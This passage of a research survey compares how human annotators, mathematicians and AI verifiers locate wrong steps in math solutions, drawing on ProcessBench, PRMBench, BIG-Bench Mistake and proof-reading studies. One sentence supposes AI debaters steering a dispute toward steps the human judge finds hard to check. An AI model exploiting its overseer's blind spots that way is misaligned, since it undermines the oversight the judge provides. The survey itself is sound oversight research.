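For flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the shares are 47.8%, 25.6% and 26.6%. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.54, which should equal 3(1 − p), so p is about 0.82. Dividing the third by the second gives 1.04, which should equal 2(1 − p), so p is about 0.48. The two estimates of p should agree but don't, and the other sets of flawed solutions show the same mismatch.

| Flawed solutions from | p from the first two shares | p from the last two shares |
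|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| MATH | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.82 | 0.48 |

The flawless solutions follow this pattern too, although few of them needed a fifth annotator, so their second estimates are less reliable.

No single value of p fits the data. If p were 0.82 for every flawed Omni-MATH solution, about 11% of the settled ones would have needed a fifth annotator, but 26.6% did. The researchers would also have discarded only about 4% of these solutions, compared with the 30% they discarded across the whole dataset.

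The most likely reason is that mistakes concentrate on hard solutions. If the first three annotators disagree about a solution, it is probably difficult, so the fourth and fifth are more likely to get it wrong too. For example, the Omni-MATH shares fit exactly if annotators were always right on 31% of the settled flawed solutions and right 48% of the time on the rest, though many other mixtures would fit just as well. Differences in skill between annotators would not explain the pattern if the researchers assigned solutions at random, because each additional annotator would have the same average chance of being right.

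The assumptions behind this calculation are crude. Real annotators sometimes make the same mistake, and if three of them do, the wrong answer becomes the reference label. The calculation also leaves out the discarded solutions, on which annotators were probably least reliable. And "right" only means that an annotator gave the answer that three people eventually agreed on. An annotator who gave a different answer may have had a reasonable view of an ambiguous step.

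Even so, the mismatch suggests that a single average accuracy describes a human judge poorly. If debaters tend to steer their dispute to steps that are hard to judge, the judge will be less accurate on those steps than on the average step.

### Agreement on simpler tasks

People agree much more often when the reasoning is simple and the rules are clear. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of 2,186 step-by-step answers written by PaLM 2, a Google language model. The dataset covers five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as they change places, deducing an order from clues, doing multi-step arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order (Dyck languages). The researchers labelled the bracket task mostly by computer, because its answers vary little in form. For each of the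 other four tasks, annotators labelled 300 answers, 255 of which had a wrong final result.

The annotators had no special expertise but followed written guidelines. They judged the steps in order and stopped at the first wrong one. At least three people labelled each answer, and the researchers used the majority label when the annotators disagreed. Agreement was close to perfect on all four tasks.

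| Task | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Word sorting | 0.979 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0.984 |
| Logical deduction | 0.996 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 0.998 |

One task required PaLM 2 to sort the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step left out "hypochlorite", giving the order as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa", but its fifth step listed all four words correctly. The reference label marks the fourth step as the mistake. An annotator can find it just by comparing two short lists.

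These alphas can't be compared directly with the percentages from *ProcessBench*, because alpha corrects for chance. Still, annotators without expertise agreed almost perfectly about sorting and arithmetic, while mathematicians with reference solutions were unanimous on fewer than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained after filtering. The tasks explain much of this gap. Tyen and colleagues chose theirs partly because mistakes were likely to be unambiguous and easy to identify without expert knowledge.

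The arithmetic task also shows that high agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Of the 300 answers, 255 had a wrong final result, but the labels record a mistake in only 238. At least 17 answers with a wrong result therefore have the label "no mistake". A wrong result in arithmetic normally means that some step is wrong, so annotators may have missed an error in about 7% or more of the answers with wrong results. However, some of these results may have been correct, because the researchers required an exact text match and would have counted a correct number in an unexpected format as wrong. Alpha cannot distinguish between these explanations.

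In logical deduction, by contrast, more answers are labeled as containing a mistake (294 of 300) than have a wrong result (255). At least 39 of the 45 answers with a right result are therefore labeled as containing a mistake, so the annotators were evidently not just inferring the quality of the steps from the final result.

### A human score on planted errors

Researchers can measure accuracy without relying on other annotators by putting errors into correct solutions, so that they know where the errors are. For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to include eight kinds of error, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions and false statements made with great confidence. A ninth category contains several correct solutions to the same problem and no errors. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the dataset and judged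 more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, so some of the reference labels are probably wrong as well.

To obtain a human score, the researchers recruited three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or equivalent qualifications and randomly drew 50 solutions from each of nine categories. Each volunteer judged three categories. Apparently only one person judged each solution, so the results do not measure agreement between volunteers, and a difference between categories could be a difference between volunteers. The overall human score was 83.8. Scores for the error categories ranged from 80.2 for finding redundant steps to 86.1 for confident false statements. The volunteers scored 96.2 on solutions without errors.

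The volunteers' score of 83.8 is a weighted sum of the ordinary F1 scores for correct and for wrong steps, not the percentage of steps they judged correctly. The published model results match a plain average of the two F1 scores. About 16% of the steps in the full dataset are wrong. At that share, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct steps and flags 90% of wrong ones would score about 84, and so would one that accepts 97% of correct steps but flags only 66% of wrong ones.

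In the category without errors, the only possible mistake is to mark a correct step as wrong, so if the score is the ordinary F1 for correct steps, 96.2 implies that the volunteer accepted about 93% of them. If the volunteers accepted correct steps at the same rate in the other categories, an overall score of 83.8 would correspond to detecting roughly 80% of wrong steps. This estimate is rough because it applies one person's rate to all three volunteers and assumes that their sample had the same share of wrong steps as the full dataset. It also counts redundant steps as wrong even when they are valid.

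Song and colleagues compare the human score of 83.8 with 68.8 for the best models they tested. Unlike the model scores, the human score equals the mean of the averages for three groups of categories. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0, one of the two best models, would score 71.1 if its score were calculated the same way. The gap between people and models would then be about 13 points instead of 15.

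### Time and access to answers

Pandit and colleagues put far more work into each label. Building *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours of human work for 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. In a pilot, they labelled three solutions themselves, discussed examples with the annotators and revised the instructions. Every solution in the main work then went through one round of annotation and three of review. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

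On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. For 200 solutions, these averages total 510 hours, which matches the reported figure if the 63 minutes cover all three reviews. The initial grading alone would then have taken nearly 10 minutes per step. By contrast, the PRM800K labeler who rated the solution about the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000 spent 4 minutes and 38 seconds rating seven steps, including five alternative versions of the third, and rejected both versions that contained the false factorisation. This is only one example, on a much easier problem, but it shows how much the work of labelling a step can vary.

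The *Hard2Verify* annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models. Annotators who relied on language models could have repeated some of the models' mistakes in labels that researchers then use to grade models, although the human reviews should have caught some of these mistakes. Pandit and colleagues do not report how often annotators disagreed or how many labels the reviews changed, so nobody can tell from the hours spent how accurate a first reading was.

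The table shows what help annotators had when they produced each human figure.

| Dataset | Annotators | Answers available to them | Published measure of human performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Labelers who passed a screening test | Final answers | None beyond the 75% entry threshold |
| *ProcessBench* | Doctoral-level experts | Final answers and reference solutions | Unanimity of the first three on 47.8% to 95.9% of kept solutions |
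| MR-GSM8K | Trained annotators, two per solution | Solutions with wrong answers already marked | None |
| *Hard2Verify* | 52 annotators, 35 with graduate degrees | Official solutions | None |
| BIG-Bench Mistake | People without special expertise | None described | Alpha of 0.979 to 0.998 |
| PRMBench | Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or equivalent | None described | Score of 83.8 |

All the agreement measured on Olympiad-level problems thus comes from annotators who had a correct solution to consult. A judge supervising a system more capable than any available expert would often have no such solution. The hesitation that Zheng and colleagues observed suggests that annotators would agree less without one, but none of these teams tested this by having two groups check the same work, one with correct solutions and one without.

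## How mathematicians and students judge steps in written proofs

Mathematics education researchers study how people check proofs, with no AI involved. Their participants usually judge a whole proof, but the verdict often depends on a single step. The researchers record each reader's verdict before any review or majority vote, so their results reflect individual judgment more closely than the final labels in an AI dataset do.

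Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and found substantial disagreement. Some of the mathematicians may have judged wrongly because they overlooked something. But if they all understood the argument the same way and some demanded more justification than others, no single reference label would be right for all of them.

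### The unstated principle behind a step

Greiffenhagen (2024) explains in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* that mathematicians leave routine reasoning out of their proofs because a proof with every detail would be too long for readers to take in. To judge whether a step follows, a reader therefore has to work out which earlier statements it relies on and what general principle leads from those to the new one. Mathematics educators call this principle a warrant. If the author hasn't stated it, the reader must infer it and then decide whether it is true and whether the author may use it without proof.

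A step in a proof can have a true conclusion but a false warrant, which is the principle that connects the conclusion to the reason given for it. In the line "7 is odd, so 7 is prime", both statements are true, but the warrant is that all odd numbers are prime, and 9 is odd but not prime. A reader who checks only whether 7 is prime will miss the error.

Students can reject a flawed proof without finding a real fault in it. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, describes an earlier experiment in which he and Alcock asked 13 undergraduate mathematics majors to assess a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two did so for legitimate mathematical reasons. Counting only the verdicts would give a detection rate of 46%, although only 15% of the students had found a real fault.

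In another study that Weber describes, Selden and Selden (2003) showed eight undergraduates four arguments for the claim that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The students' first verdicts were no better than chance, but their verdicts improved as the interviewers' questions made them reflect on what they had read. In a study by Martin and Harel (1989), some trainee teachers judged proofs by their layout, accepting flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format and rejecting valid ones written in paragraphs.

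### How eight mathematicians checked proofs

Weber gave the same four arguments, and four harder ones, to eight mathematics professors and asked them to think aloud while judging each one. All eight were active researchers, but none specialised in number theory, the subject of the arguments. He told them that students had written the first four, and that the harder four were the kind of proof a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. The professors had 45 minutes for the harder arguments, and most did not reach the last two.

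| Argument | Claim | Status | Judged valid | Judged invalid | No firm verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | If 3 divides n², then 3 divides n | Flawed | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| b | Same as a | Valid | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| c | Same as a | Disputed | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| d | Same as a | Flawed | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| e | An odd perfect number leaves remainder 1 or 9 on division by 12 | Valid | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| f | Infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1 | Flawed | 0 | 8 | 0 |
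| g | 2ⁿ divides 3ⁿ − 1 only if n is 1, 2 or 4 | Valid | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| h | −3 is a square modulo every prime of the form 6k + 1 | Valid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Selden and Selden considered b valid and the other three student arguments invalid. By that standard, the professors judged 28 out of 32 correctly, while the undergraduates were right about half the time at first. None of the professors accepted a, d or f, but they had more trouble confirming that a proof was valid. Argument e came from a published proof, yet half of the professors could not decide whether one of its steps was justified.

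Weber also analysed individual steps, counting 225 occasions when a professor read a statement that could reasonably be right or wrong. The professors accepted 122 of these statements at once, without comment. They rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. They were unsure about the other 77 at first, but found a reason to accept them.

For 15 of those 77 statements, the professors constructed a small proof. One statement in argument e, for example, is that a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 is not a perfect square. One professor squared 2k + 1, got 4(k² + k) + 1, and saw that the square of an odd number always leaves remainder 1. For another 33 statements, the professors gave an informal reason without working out the details. They accepted 19 after looking at examples, and their reasons for the remaining 10 fit no category.

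Some of the checks with examples were thorough. A professor who was unsure about the same claim on perfect squares worked out the remainders of 5², 6², 7² and 8², noticed that they were all 0 or 1, and tried 24² before accepting it. In seven cases, the professor saw from an example why the statement held in general. In six, the professor looked for a counterexample and didn't find one. Professors accepted two statements after a single example. One professor tried only a = 2 before accepting that 3^a + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even.

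Altogether, the professors accepted 199 statements and constructed a proof for 15 (about 8%). They may have proved others silently, since thinking aloud does not capture every thought. Weber suggests that they could sometimes see how to turn an example into a proof but felt no need to. Or they may have wanted only a high degree of confidence before reading on.

These shortcuts did little harm because most of the statements came from valid proofs. The study provides much less evidence about how often a shortcut would lead someone to accept a false step, because only one of the harder arguments, f, was flawed, and its error is easy to find with examples. The false claim in f is that every number with remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor with the same remainder. Someone testing small numbers would soon reach 9, whose only prime factor is 3. A false step whose smallest counterexample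 is very large would be a harder test.

### Checking the structure first

Seven of the eight professors first identified the type of proof, such as a proof by contradiction, and checked that its assumptions suited that type. They checked individual lines only if the structure was acceptable. Argument d failed the structure check. Its first two lines assume that n² is a multiple of 3 and then that n = 3m, which is what the proof is supposed to show. One professor rejected it immediately for assuming the conclusion.

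The second line of d is true, however, and follows from the first by the theorem being proved, so a reader has to know what the proof is meant to establish to see the fault. Argument c skips the same inference. It rewrites n² = 3x as n · n = 3x and concludes that 3 divides n. Yet all eight professors rejected d, and only five rejected c. Writing n² as a product probably made readers more likely to accept c, because it reminded them of the theorem that a prime dividing a product divides one of its factors, which would justify the step.

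The professors also said they read proofs differently depending on how well they knew the subject. One said he trusted his intuition about the flow of an argument in his own field but checked every step logically in an unfamiliar one. Another said he would work through a proof carefully in his own field but would probably just believe a published proof in a field he did not know.

Mathematicians often say that they look over a whole proof before reading the details, but this may not be what they do. For *Expert and novice approaches to reading mathematical proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock recorded people's eye movements as they judged proofs on a screen. According to a summary prepared for a mathematics reading group, 12 research mathematicians and 18 undergraduates each judged six proofs. The researchers checked when the mathematicians first looked at each line and found no sign that they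 had looked over the whole proof first. For *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (2018), Inglis and Alcock tracked experts reading entire research papers and again found no evidence of skimming.

This is a reason to be cautious about interviews in which mathematicians describe their own reading. It does not rule out the structure check that Weber observed, because a reader can often recognise the type of proof from its opening lines, as one professor did when argument b began "Suppose to the contrary".

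Eye movements did differ between experts and students. Undergraduates spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for mathematicians. Mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines about 50% more often. On average, they made 14.9 more of these movements when a step needed a warrant than when it did not, while undergraduates made 5.0 more. In a 2016 blog post for Oxford University Press, one of the two researchers notes that the difference was especially marked when a proof's author had left the justification implicit.

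Looking back at the previous line may mean that a reader is searching for a warrant, but it does not show that they found the right one. The mathematicians were unanimous on only three of the six proofs, which they judged invalid. The undergraduates could not reliably identify the invalid proofs, even these three. People may also read a proof in much the same way whether they are asked to check it or to understand it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked experts and novices to assess one proof and understand another, and found negligible differences in how they read for the two tasks.

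### Agreement on typical proofs

In a larger study, *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof, and found much more agreement. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) summarise the results in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*

| Type of argument | Result |
|---|---|
| Two typical textbook proofs | Over 98% agreement that they were valid |
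| Argument from empirical evidence alone | Unanimously rejected |
| Computer-assisted proof | 62% accepted it |
| Purely visual proof | 39% accepted it |

The mathematicians viewed the visual and computer-assisted proofs as atypical and knew that many colleagues might judge these proofs differently. Weber and Czocher concluded that mathematicians have a strong consensus on typical proofs that use standard methods of inference.

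One explanation is that mathematicians do not use a single definition of proof. In a talk, Weber (2015) described proof as a "cluster concept", a category with several characteristic properties, none of which alone determines whether something belongs to it. For example, a proof is convincing, and a human mathematician can survey it and fill in every gap. Textbook proofs have all of these properties, so readers agree that they are proofs. A computer-assisted proof may be convincing but too long for anyone to survey, and mathematicians disagree about how much that matters.

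This consensus does not show that mathematicians reliably find subtle errors, because none of the five tested whether readers could find a false step in an otherwise ordinary proof. The textbook proofs were sound, so a careless reader would have accepted them too. The one argument that everyone rejected offered only empirical evidence, which any trained mathematician knows is not a proof. The results are therefore compatible with the substantial disagreement over the calculus argument.

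### Mistakes or different standards

Argument c in Weber's study is the clearest case of professors applying different standards. All eight noticed the theorem about primes that would fill the gap, but they disagreed about whether a student could rely on it without saying so. One judged the proof invalid, reasoning that a teacher would not set this problem to students who already knew the theorem. Another called it correct and valid but doubted that it would be acceptable from a student who had not yet proved the theorem. A third could not decide without knowing what the student's class had covered.

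Inglis and colleagues also interpret their results as evidence that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. Most of the mathematicians who had accepted the calculus argument kept their verdict after seeing a reason that others had given for rejecting it. If these mathematicians had just missed the problem, learning about it should have changed their minds. Applied mathematicians were also more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, which could reflect different norms in the two fields.

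But mistakes could also explain both results. People sometimes defend a verdict they have already given, even after hearing a good objection. Pure mathematicians may have more practice at finding gaps in this kind of argument. The mathematicians who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it, as one would expect if some of those who accepted it had been unsure whether a step was justified. Asking each person whether they noticed the problem before they gave a verdict would help separate the two explanations.

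Who mathematicians think wrote a proof can affect how strictly they judge it and how carefully they read it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) interviewed nine mathematicians about three proofs that left out some details, such as definitions of new variables. The mathematicians mostly accepted the proofs when the researchers attributed them to a colleague, but became more critical when the same text was attributed to a student. Some held students to a different standard, explaining that students need to show more of their reasoning. But one admitted that she had assumed the colleague's proof was correct while reading it, which may cause a reader to miss errors. Everyone saw the colleague's version first, so part of the change may have come from reading the proof a second time and being asked to grade it.

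Journal referees face the same problem with gaps. Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 publishing employees, who told him that referees rarely find a plain mistake and more often find a part of the proof they cannot follow. Referees sometimes disagree about whether such a gap is serious enough to stop the argument from being a proof. Unlike the participants in these experiments, referees can ask the author to fill the gap. Authors often succeed, which means that the step was sound and needed only more explanation. Occasionally they fail and withdraw the paper, so a reader with strict standards will sometimes catch a real error by objecting to a missing justification.

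## How well models find the wrong step when the answer can be checked

Most tests of how well models check reasoning steps use problems with a known final answer. Researchers use the answer to collect flawed solutions, because a solution that reaches a wrong answer nearly always contains a wrong step. The model being tested sees only the problem and the written solution, not the known answer, and has to find the mistake in the reasoning.

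### How the two kinds of verifier work

A PRM starts as an ordinary language model, which processes text from left to right and predicts the next word. Zheng and colleagues made one from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, by replacing the component that predicts the next word with one that classifies a step as right or wrong. They trained it on the PRM800K labels, counting neutral steps as right, to classify each step at the line break that follows it. The PRM processes a solution once, from left to right, so its score for line 4 of the fraction solution depends only on the problem and lines 1 to 4. It must score line 6, where the solver drops a minus sign, without first writing out the subtraction.

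A prompted critic can write out its reasoning. Zheng and colleagues gave each critic a problem and a solution in numbered paragraphs, and asked for the number of the first wrong paragraph. In one example, the problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but then applies the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), when the two cosines actually have opposite signs. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba that reasons at length before answering, accepted the earlier paragraphs but questioned this rule. It tried θ = 30°, found that cos 150° is the negative of cos 30°, and correctly identified the paragraph that used the rule as the first error. Weber's professors also sometimes checked a doubtful statement by trying an example.

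A critic's written reasoning can differ each time it runs, so researchers often collect several critiques and take the most common answer. This improves accuracy but multiplies the computation needed. Some newer process reward models (PRMs), called generative PRMs, also write an analysis of each step before judging it, which makes the distinction between critics and PRMs less clear.

### Early results on simple tasks

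In 2023, general models were poor at finding mistakes even in simple reasoning. Tyen and colleagues tested five of them on BIG-Bench Mistake, where annotators without special expertise had agreed almost perfectly. Only one of its five tasks, multi-step arithmetic, is mathematical. The researchers asked for the first mistake in three ways: one question about the whole solution, a yes-or-no question about each step, and a request to reason in writing about each step before answering. GPT-4 did best overall. The table shows how often it located the first mistake exactly or correctly reported that there was none.

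| Task | One question | Yes or no per step | Written check per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 65.3% | 90.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 10.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0% | 42.7% | 41.0% |
| Closing brackets | 17.1% | 44.3% | 41.0% |
| Average | 39.8% | 52.9% | 43.4% |

Written checks produced both the best and the worst result in the table. Tyen and colleagues found that checking each step separately, and especially in writing, made models more likely to reject flawless solutions. They suggest that each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. But on logical deduction, where GPT-4 scored 10.3%, it seems to have accepted most of the flawed solutions. False alarms on flawless solutions cannot explain that score, because 294 of the 300 solutions contain a mistake. When the researchers used GPT-4's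 verdicts to predict which final answers were wrong, it scored 24, while a verifier that rejected every solution would have scored 78.

The same researchers tested whether a model could correct a mistake when told where it was. They told PaLM 2 which step in its solution was the first wrong one, had it write a different step there, and let it continue to a new answer. Between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers became right, depending on the task. When they picked the step at random instead, 5% to 22% became right, so the correct location helped, but some of the improvement came from trying again.

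Rewriting a step can also make a right answer wrong, because some solutions reach the right answer despite a mistake. On the object-tracking task, 6.7% of right answers became wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model with 50% of its answers right would improve to 68.6%, while one with 99% right would fall to 92.8%. In their simulations of less reliable mistake finders, rewriting corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong on most tasks, once 60% to 70% of the mistake locations were right. GPT-4's best average was 52.9%.

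### First results on ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng et al., December 2024) tested models that are now old, but its results are still useful because they compare many verifiers on the same human-labelled solutions. The first five columns of figures are F1 scores, and the last two are the accuracies used to calculate the Omni-MATH score.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average | Omni-MATH errors located | Flawless Omni-MATH solutions passed |
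|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 | 14.0% | 41.9% |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (critic) | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 36.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o (critic) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 | 45.2% | 65.6% |
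| QwQ-32B-Preview (critic) | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| o1-mini (critic) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 | 74.8% | 91.7% |

All of these verifiers did worse on Olympiad-level problems than on grade-school ones, but scores dropped most for the PRMs that other teams had released. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 on GSM8K and 21.0 on Omni-MATH. The choice of threshold explains little of this drop. Zheng and colleagues used the threshold that worked best on GSM8K for all the problems, but the best possible threshold for Omni-MATH raised this PRM's score there only to 23.1.

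The table gives QwQ an advantage over GPT-4o because it reports the most common answer from eight attempts for the open models, including QwQ, but uses one attempt each for GPT-4o and o1-mini. With a single attempt, QwQ averages 49.1, well below GPT-4o's 61.9. Voting raised the share of error-free OlympiadBench solutions that QwQ correctly judged to be error-free from 31.9% to 54.6%, so many of its false alarms must have varied between attempts. Voting helped Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct much less, raising its average from 58.5 to 61.2.

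The share of flawless solutions a verifier accepts gives a rough estimate of how often it accepts a single correct step. These Omni-MATH solutions have 7.4 steps on average. If false alarms were independent from step to step, o1-mini would have accepted nearly 99% of correct steps and GPT-4o about 94%. Over a whole solution, that difference of about 4 percentage points per step is enough to explain why o1-mini rejected one flawless solution in twelve and GPT-4o rejected one in three.

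### Labels from people, sampling and other models

Zheng and colleagues suspected that the released PRMs did badly on hard problems because of the labels they were trained on. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by training PRMs on four sets of labels. One was the human labels of PRM800K. Two were Monte Carlo labels, which depend on whether a model can still reach the right answer from a step. For the fourth, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each step directly. The table gives F1 scores on *ProcessBench*.

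| Source of the labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, own data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, own data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

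The two rows marked "own data" give the cleanest comparison, because the solutions are the same and only the labels differ. Monte Carlo labels worked better on grade-school problems and much worse on Olympiad-level ones. The PRM trained on them passed only 54.4% of flawless Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.4% for the one trained on the model judge's labels. One would expect this if Monte Carlo labelling marks valid steps as wrong when the model that continues the solution is too weak to finish it. The PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data passed 95.0% of the flawless solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors.

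The human labels gave the best result with the fewest samples, but the solutions they covered also differed from those in the other training sets. These solutions all answered problems from the MATH collection, yet the PRM trained on them still did best on the two Olympiad-level sets. Part of its lead may come from a shared labeling convention, since PRM800K and *ProcessBench* both rely on human judgments of the first error.

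A Monte Carlo label also depends on how many continuations must succeed. Zhang and colleagues generated eight continuations from each step and tried every threshold. Accuracy was highest when one success was enough to label the step correct, and fell as they required more. Feng and colleagues derived the same rule from their two axioms. The rule also has a practical advantage here, because requiring more successes would reject more valid steps in problems that the model can barely solve.

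#### How reliable the model-made labels were

The *ProcessBench* results for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct suggest how accurate its labels were. With one attempt per solution, it located 33.7% of the errors in flawed Omni-MATH solutions and judged 88.4% of the flawless ones correct. On GSM8K, the figures were 61.4% and 98.4%. A PRM trained on this model's verdicts would learn from labels that miss or misplace many errors, particularly on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues used a different prompt and different solutions, so the error rates in their training data probably differed.

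The two automatic methods also often gave different labels. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if Monte Carlo labelling and the model judge put the first error in the same place, which left about 40% of the data. If each solution has one correct label, each of the other 60% was mislabelled by at least one method. Matching labels can still be wrong, because both methods can miss the same error. Even so, a PRM trained on the 40% they kept did about as well on *ProcessBench* as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

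Zhang and colleagues applied this filter to an expanded set of labels to train the PRMs they released. The 7-billion-parameter PRM averaged 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, and the 72-billion-parameter PRM averaged 78.3. Even the smaller PRM did better than the far larger model that had helped label its training data, which scored 61.2. This seems possible because the filter removes many of the judge's mistakes before training.

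More recent work has tried to train PRMs without step annotations. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a PRM trained this way beat a prompted model judge by 8 F1 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) replaces Monte Carlo scores with a measure that favours steps that move a model towards the known answer. PRMs trained on this measure were consistently better at finding errors than those trained on Monte Carlo scores. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found a very low F1 for a PRM trained on automatic "pseudo-labels". The PRM by Zhang and colleagues had the best overall score in that comparison, which the paper attributes to that PRM's large amount of step-level training data.

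#### Flawed solutions with right answers

Monte Carlo labels should be least reliable when a solution reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, since the successful continuation makes the step look correct. *ProcessBench* contains 521 such solutions, and Zhang and colleagues report how often PRMs located the errors in them. The table uses these percentages and the scores for all flawed solutions to calculate the accuracy on wrong-answer solutions too, for the three harder problem sets combined.

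| PRM | Errors located when the answer is wrong | Errors located when the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels | 11% | 4% |
| Trained on PRM800K's human labels | 38% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, filtered labels | 69% | 66% |

The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels misses most errors when the final answer is right, but a right answer makes little difference to the other two. The PRM trained on human labels misses about two thirds of the errors in solutions with right answers and nearly as large a share in those with wrong answers, so it is weak at detecting errors in general.

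Researchers often evaluate a PRM by having it choose the best of several solutions and checking the final answer. This can favour a PRM that overlooks flawed steps, because one that correctly lowers the score of a solution with a wrong step is less likely to choose it, even when its final answer is right. When Zhang and colleagues had PRMs choose among eight solutions, the one trained on their own Monte Carlo labels got 65.9% right and the one trained on human labels got 64.9%, although the latter did better on *ProcessBench*. The gap is small, however, and taking the most common answer without any PRM did better than both, at 66.2%.

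Song and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between how well seven PRMs chose good answers and how well they judged steps (rank correlation −0.05). Zhang and colleagues also found that several PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. Since the last step usually states the answer, these PRMs may largely be judging whether the answer looks right. A PRM's success at choosing answers, including the 78.2% that Lightman and colleagues reported, is therefore weak evidence that it can judge a single step.

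### Error detection on PRMBench

PRMBench requires a verdict on every step, so its results show acceptance and detection rates directly. In 2025, o1-mini and an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 tied for the best model score, 68.8, but Song and colleagues ran o1-mini on only 394 of the 6,216 solutions to save money.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged | PRMBench score |
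|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 54.2 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.0, reasoning version | 89.0% | 49.8% | 68.8 |

The two PRMs in the table accept nearly every step. Gemini scores higher than GPT-4o because it raises fewer false alarms, although it also misses more errors. If about 16% of the steps were wrong, as in the full dataset, fewer than half of the steps Gemini flagged would be wrong. The human volunteers scored 83.8, and the earlier rough estimate was that they accepted 93% of correct steps and caught 80% of wrong ones. If that is about right, their main advantage over Gemini was that they missed far fewer errors.

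Part of this advantage comes from what PRMBench counts as an error. Two of its categories cover redundant steps and circular reasoning, and a redundant step can be valid. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.6 on false statements made with great confidence but only 50.4 on redundant steps, where the volunteers scored 80.2. The model's training labels marked whether steps were correct, so they did little to train it to reject steps that were merely unnecessary.

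The general models did about equally well wherever the error occurred, while the PRMs did better when the error came later in the solution. Giving general models worked examples in the prompt had little effect. GPT-4o scored 68.1 with no examples and 66.8 with two, and Song and colleagues used two examples for their main results. The difference of 1.3 points is small, but the best few models in the main results were only a point or two apart.

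### Planted and natural errors

The two benchmarks rank some verifiers differently. The 7-billion-parameter PRM by Zhang and colleagues scored higher than GPT-4o on *ProcessBench* (73.5 to 61.9) but lower on PRMBench (65.5 to 66.8). One possible reason is that *ProcessBench* contains mistakes that models made while trying to solve a problem, whereas the errors in PRMBench were inserted by GPT-4o.

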